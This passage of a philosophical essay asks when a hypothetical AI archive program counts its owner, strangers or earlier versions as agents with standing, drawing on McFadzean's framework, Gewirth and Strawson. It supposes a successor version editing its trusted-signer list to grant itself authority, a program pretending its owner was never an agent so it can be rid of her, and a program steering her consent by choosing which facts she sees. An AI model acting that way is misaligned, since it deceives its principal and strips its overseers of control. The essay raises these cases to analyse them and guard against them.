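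McFadzean has also tested how authority passes to a replacement. Third-party notes on *IX.2 — Authorized Succession Integrity (ASI)*, dated 26 January 2026, describe four preregistered experiments. In one, two candidate successors had bit-for-bit identical internal states and behaviour, and differed only in who had signed their certificates. The verifier gave authority to the one with a trusted signer, which then ran for five steps, and rejected the other before it could act. In another, the system withdrew authority halfway through a handover without the successor's cooperation. Neither version then had authority, and the system went into a holding state.

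If the archive program worked this way, it would reject the version 8 with the commission's certificate, however closely that version resembled version 7. But if version 7 is allowed to edit the list of trusted signers, it can add the commission or itself. The notes say the experiments don't establish resistance to impersonation or attack, or that the certificates are held securely.

The verifier also doesn't check whether a signer is an agent. It would accept the owner's key whether it came from her or from a script. This counts against the claim that only an agent can give authority, at least as a description of how such a machine works. The designers could insist on the claim as a principle, but the certificates wouldn't enforce it.

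*Authority Without Identity* (2026), third-party notes on a post about these experiments, also raises a regress problem. Whoever revokes authority seems to need authority to do so, and someone must have granted that too. The chain has to end with somebody whose authority no one granted. The archive's owner may have hers because she wrote the records and bought the disks. If version 8 claimed to be its own source of authority, we would have to explain why her claim is good and version 8's is not, and we couldn't do that by appealing to the lineage.

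### People outside the line

Suppose the archive holds letters in which a friend of the owner describes her own illness. The friend didn't build the program or give it any authority, so she has no standing under the lineage rule, even though she could lose her job if the letters were published. A burglar who built his own archive program would have standing with it, but his victims would not. *Structural Alignment II* accepts that a system with a destructive source of authority would be "faithfully destructive", and treats who should hold authority as a question for governance.

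The best reply for the friend is McFadzean's theorem on consent. According to third-party notes on *IV.5 — Adversarially Robust Consent (ARC)*, a reflectively closed agent may endorse a modification m only if everyone it materially affects consents:

RC(s) ∧ Endorse(s, m) ⇒ for every agent a, Consent(s, a, m) or ¬Affects(s, m, a)

Consent has to be explicit and free of deception, coercion, dependency, distorted beliefs and the deliberate removal of other options. It must also be *counterfactually stable*, which means that a would still authorise m if a made the decision without any such interference. The theorem isn't limited to the lineage, so it appears to protect the friend.

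But it is hard to combine with the lineage rule. According to a summary of the consent theorem in the notes on *IV.6*, authorisation requires sovereignty, which only agents in the lineage have. If so, the friend can't authorise anything, and the program can't publish her letters even if she begs it to, because publication would affect her without her valid consent.

The formula also covers only agents, and the friend doesn't qualify through the program's authority, because that authority doesn't depend on her agency. The other way for her to qualify is as an epistemic agent, which is modelled as an agent only for prediction. *Explaining Axionic Alignment IV* (2025) gives adversaries this status. But the program may stop modelling the friend as an agent once it can predict her with a device model. A better model would then end her protection, which McFadzean's argument should prevent.

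According to third-party notes, *The Axionic Constitution*, a charter dated 20 December 2025, avoids this by protecting any entity that has a kernel, the internal structure described in the essay *The Sovereign Kernel*, regardless of who authorised the entity. The friend has a kernel, and she still has it when a system models her better.

The *Constitution* denies that such agency is a matter of degree. The third-party *Axionic Glossary* calls it "scalar", meaning that it comes in degrees, and says its definitions prevail in a conflict. If agency comes in degrees, someone has to decide how much is enough for standing, and a successor could raise the threshold.

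### Gewirth's argument from consistency

The *Constitution* also gives a reason for protecting strangers. If an agent claims standing for itself but denies it to another entity with the same structure, it "introduces an arbitrary restriction that collapses kernel coherence". The philosopher Alan Gewirth made a much more detailed argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978):

1. When I act, I do so for a purpose that I regard as worth pursuing.
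2. I need freedom and a basic level of well-being to pursue any purpose at all.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. I must therefore claim a right to them, because otherwise I would have to accept that others may take away what I must have.
5. My reason for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent with purposes has the same reason, so I must accept that they have the same right.

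Gewirth concluded that an agent who denies these rights to others contradicts itself. Unlike the lineage rule, his argument protects the friend and even the burglar. The burglar has no right to the payroll files, but he keeps his basic rights.

The main objection is to the fourth step. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams argued that I can want others to leave me alone, and resist them if they don't, without claiming that they have a duty to do so. If I have only a reason to protect myself, consistency requires me to admit only that you have a reason to protect yourself. Similarly, a chess player can attack her opponent's king while accepting that he has the same reason to protect it as she has to protect hers.

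Deryck Beyleveld's *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991) defends Gewirth at length, relying on the difference between wanting something and demanding it. If I demand that others leave me free *because* I am an agent, I can't reject the same demand from another agent. The chess player makes no such demand on her opponent. The dispute is about whether every agent has to make this demand, or whether an agent could defend itself without making it. An archive program that hides its backups from intruders doesn't obviously claim that intruders owe it anything.

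The *Axionic Agency FAQ* gives a shorter argument that harming an agent is incoherent, because evaluating the harm presupposes the agency that the harm would destroy. But a murderer deciding whether to kill presupposes only his own agency, not the victim's agency that the killing would destroy.

Gewirth's argument applies only to agents, so it can't stop the program from denying that its owner is one. Consistency still limits the reasons the program can give. A copy of the program, running on the same kind of machine with the same inputs, could predict all its outputs. If full predictability prevents the owner from being an agent, it prevents the program from being one too. The program could accept that neither of them is an agent, but it would then have to stop claiming standing for itself. Or it could say that only predictability *by this program* matters. The *Constitution* forbids rules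 that favour one agent in this way, and the program would have to explain why its own predictions affect the owner's status when the copy's predictions don't affect its own.

### Strawson on learning how people work

The philosopher P. F. Strawson asked a similar question about people in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). If we became convinced that *determinism* is true, so that earlier causes fix everything anyone does, would we have a reason to stop resenting people who hurt us and feeling grateful to those who help us?

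Strawson called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness *reactive attitudes*. We have them towards people we treat as participants in ordinary relationships. We can also take an *objective attitude* towards a person and see them as someone to manage, treat or train. Some facts lead us to stop resenting a particular act, such as that the man who stepped on my hand was pushed. Others lead us to take the objective attitude towards the person, such as that he is a small child or has severe delusions.

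If determinism is true, it doesn't follow that any of these facts is true of everyone. A sane adult's actions would have causes, as would a deluded man's, but we could still tell the two men apart. Strawson also thought that human beings couldn't give up reactive attitudes altogether. He added that if we could choose, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism wouldn't settle it.

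Similarly, when the archive program gets a complete model of its owner, it learns how she makes decisions. This alone doesn't show that she is confused or that someone is forcing her. If the model shows that a stroke has destroyed her ability to understand what she signs, the program has a reason to stop relying on her signature. That reason is the damage, which a less capable program could have learned about from her doctor.

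Strawson's point about human nature doesn't carry over to machines. People may be unable to take the objective attitude towards everyone all the time, but an archive program may have no reactive attitudes. It therefore needs a reason to treat the owner as a participant, and the argument from authority gives it one as long as it acts on her instructions.

Critics have also argued that determinism would excuse everyone by the standards we already use. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom imagined a man who decides to kill because neuroscientists manipulate his brain. Most people wouldn't blame him. Pereboom then changed the story in stages until the decision had ordinary causes, and argued that no stage introduces a difference that matters to blame.

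Even if Pereboom is right about blame, it doesn't follow that a person's consent stops counting. A patient who deserves no blame can still refuse an operation. But manipulation does matter to consent, and a program that can predict its owner perfectly may also be able to make her agree. If it selects which facts to show her so that she will approve a release, it will predict her approval correctly, but that approval will be invalid by McFadzean's test because the program interfered with her beliefs. The program therefore has more reason to check that it hasn't corrupted her consent as its model of her improves, because a better model gives it more ways to do so.

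### Correcting an error and revoking a status

A system must sometimes be able to stop counting something as an agent, or it could never correct a mistake. Correcting a mistake about the owner means concluding that she never had the status of an agent, much as an annulment declares that a marriage was never valid. Revoking her status would instead end something she had, as a divorce ends a valid marriage.

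The two have different effects on responsibility for past acts. *Authority After Reflection* (2026) describes a way of withdrawing authority that applies only to the future and leaves responsibility for earlier acts unchanged. An owner who sells the archive, for example, is still responsible for the releases she approved last year. This doesn't work for an owner who never existed, because nobody approved those releases.

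Correcting one link also doesn't determine what happens to the rest of the chain. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini discuss computer systems where users can pass permissions on to others, and note that there are different ways to handle the resulting chains when someone revokes a permission. One scheme might cancel every permission that descends from the revoked one, while another might keep those that have independent support. If the "owner" was a script but a real trustee separately approved version 7, the program may still have authority from the trustee.

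A program that wants to be rid of its owner has a motive to claim it has discovered that she was never an agent, when it has only decided to stop treating her as one. The program can test this claim by asking which of its earlier beliefs the discovery refutes. If it believed that she was reading its messages and deciding how to reply, evidence that a script sent the replies on a fixed timetable would refute that belief. A perfect forecast of her replies would not, because the program could believe that she was deciding how to reply without believing that she was unpredictable.

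The program can also check how many others the evidence would disqualify. Evidence about the script distinguishes it from real owners. But if the evidence is only that an owner's decisions have physical causes, it applies equally to every possible owner, including the people from whom the program learned what an agent is. In that case, the program has probably changed its standard for agency. Its new model's accuracy doesn't justify that change. The program might have other good reasons for it, but it would need to state them.

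### Five cases

The accounts differ in several cases. McFadzean's framework has two columns because its rule about lineage and its rule about internal structure can conflict.

| Case | McFadzean: lineage | McFadzean: structure | Gewirth | Strawson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An owner the program can now fully predict | Keeps standing while the program relies on her authority | Keeps it, since her mind hasn't changed | Keeps her rights, since she still acts for purposes | Still a participant |
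| An owner who was a script all along | Never gave valid authority, if only agents can | Never had standing | Never had rights, unless it had purposes of its own | There was never anyone to resent or thank |
| An owner in a coma | Keeps standing but can't give new instructions | Keeps it unless the loss is irreversible | Keeps her rights if she can become active again | An objective attitude for now, without loss of concern |
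| A rival who authorised nothing | No standing | Protected from harm | The same basic rights as anyone | A full participant |
| An earlier version of the program | Standing if it was an agent and is in the chain | Depends on whether it had the structure | Rights only if it can still act for purposes | Probably never a participant |

When the "owner" turns out to be a script, the program should find out who set up the script. The person who wrote it and meant the program to follow it may be the real source of authority. If a thief wrote it to impersonate the owner, there may be no such source, and the program should stop releasing documents.

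*IV.6* protects an owner in a coma because it doesn't make standing depend on competence. *The Emergent Sovereign* (2025), an essay on the framework, explains why her structure also protects her. It distinguishes the capacity for agency from its exercise, and holds that a coma interrupts only the exercise. The capacity ends when the underlying structure is irreversibly lost, or when someone destroys or replaces the pattern that makes her who she is. The essay includes infants because they already have an early form of the structure. A better model can be relevant here as evidence of something that has happened to her, since it might show that her brain can't recover.

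The practical problem is what to do with instructions she gave earlier. Suppose she told the program to release her accounts every quarter unless she objected. While she was well, her silence was some evidence that she still agreed, but in a coma she can't object. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* explains that ordinary revocation works for clear institutional events, such as an employee leaving a company, but works badly when someone gradually loses the ability to revoke a grant and no definite event signals the change. McFadzean's account of consent doesn't infer it from silence either. The program should therefore postpone the quarterly release until she wakes or someone with authority to act for her decides.

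An earlier version of the program is the hardest case for the lineage rule. The notes on *IV.6* warn against a successor that dismisses its predecessors as incoherent and their constraints as void. If version 7 was an agent and endorsed version 8, it is in version 8's lineage and seems to keep its standing forever. But in the succession experiments, authority passed from the predecessor to the successor at handover, so version 7 could no longer exercise it. The same problem arises if the owner sells the archive. She remains part of its history, yet the program shouldn't need her consent once the buyer has taken over.

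So a place in the chain can't be enough for standing. The chain also needs rules for when standing ends, such as on a sale, a resignation or an authorised handover. Under those rules, version 8 may stop asking version 7 for permission and still be bound by a promise version 7 made to the owner, just as a company's new director is bound by contracts the old one signed.

The rules also have to cover copies. If version 7 signs two successors and they disagree about a release, each can show a valid certificate from the same predecessor. *Authority Without Identity* leaves open which would be legitimate, or whether both would be. In the archive, they could ask the owner, as long as both still count her as someone who can answer.
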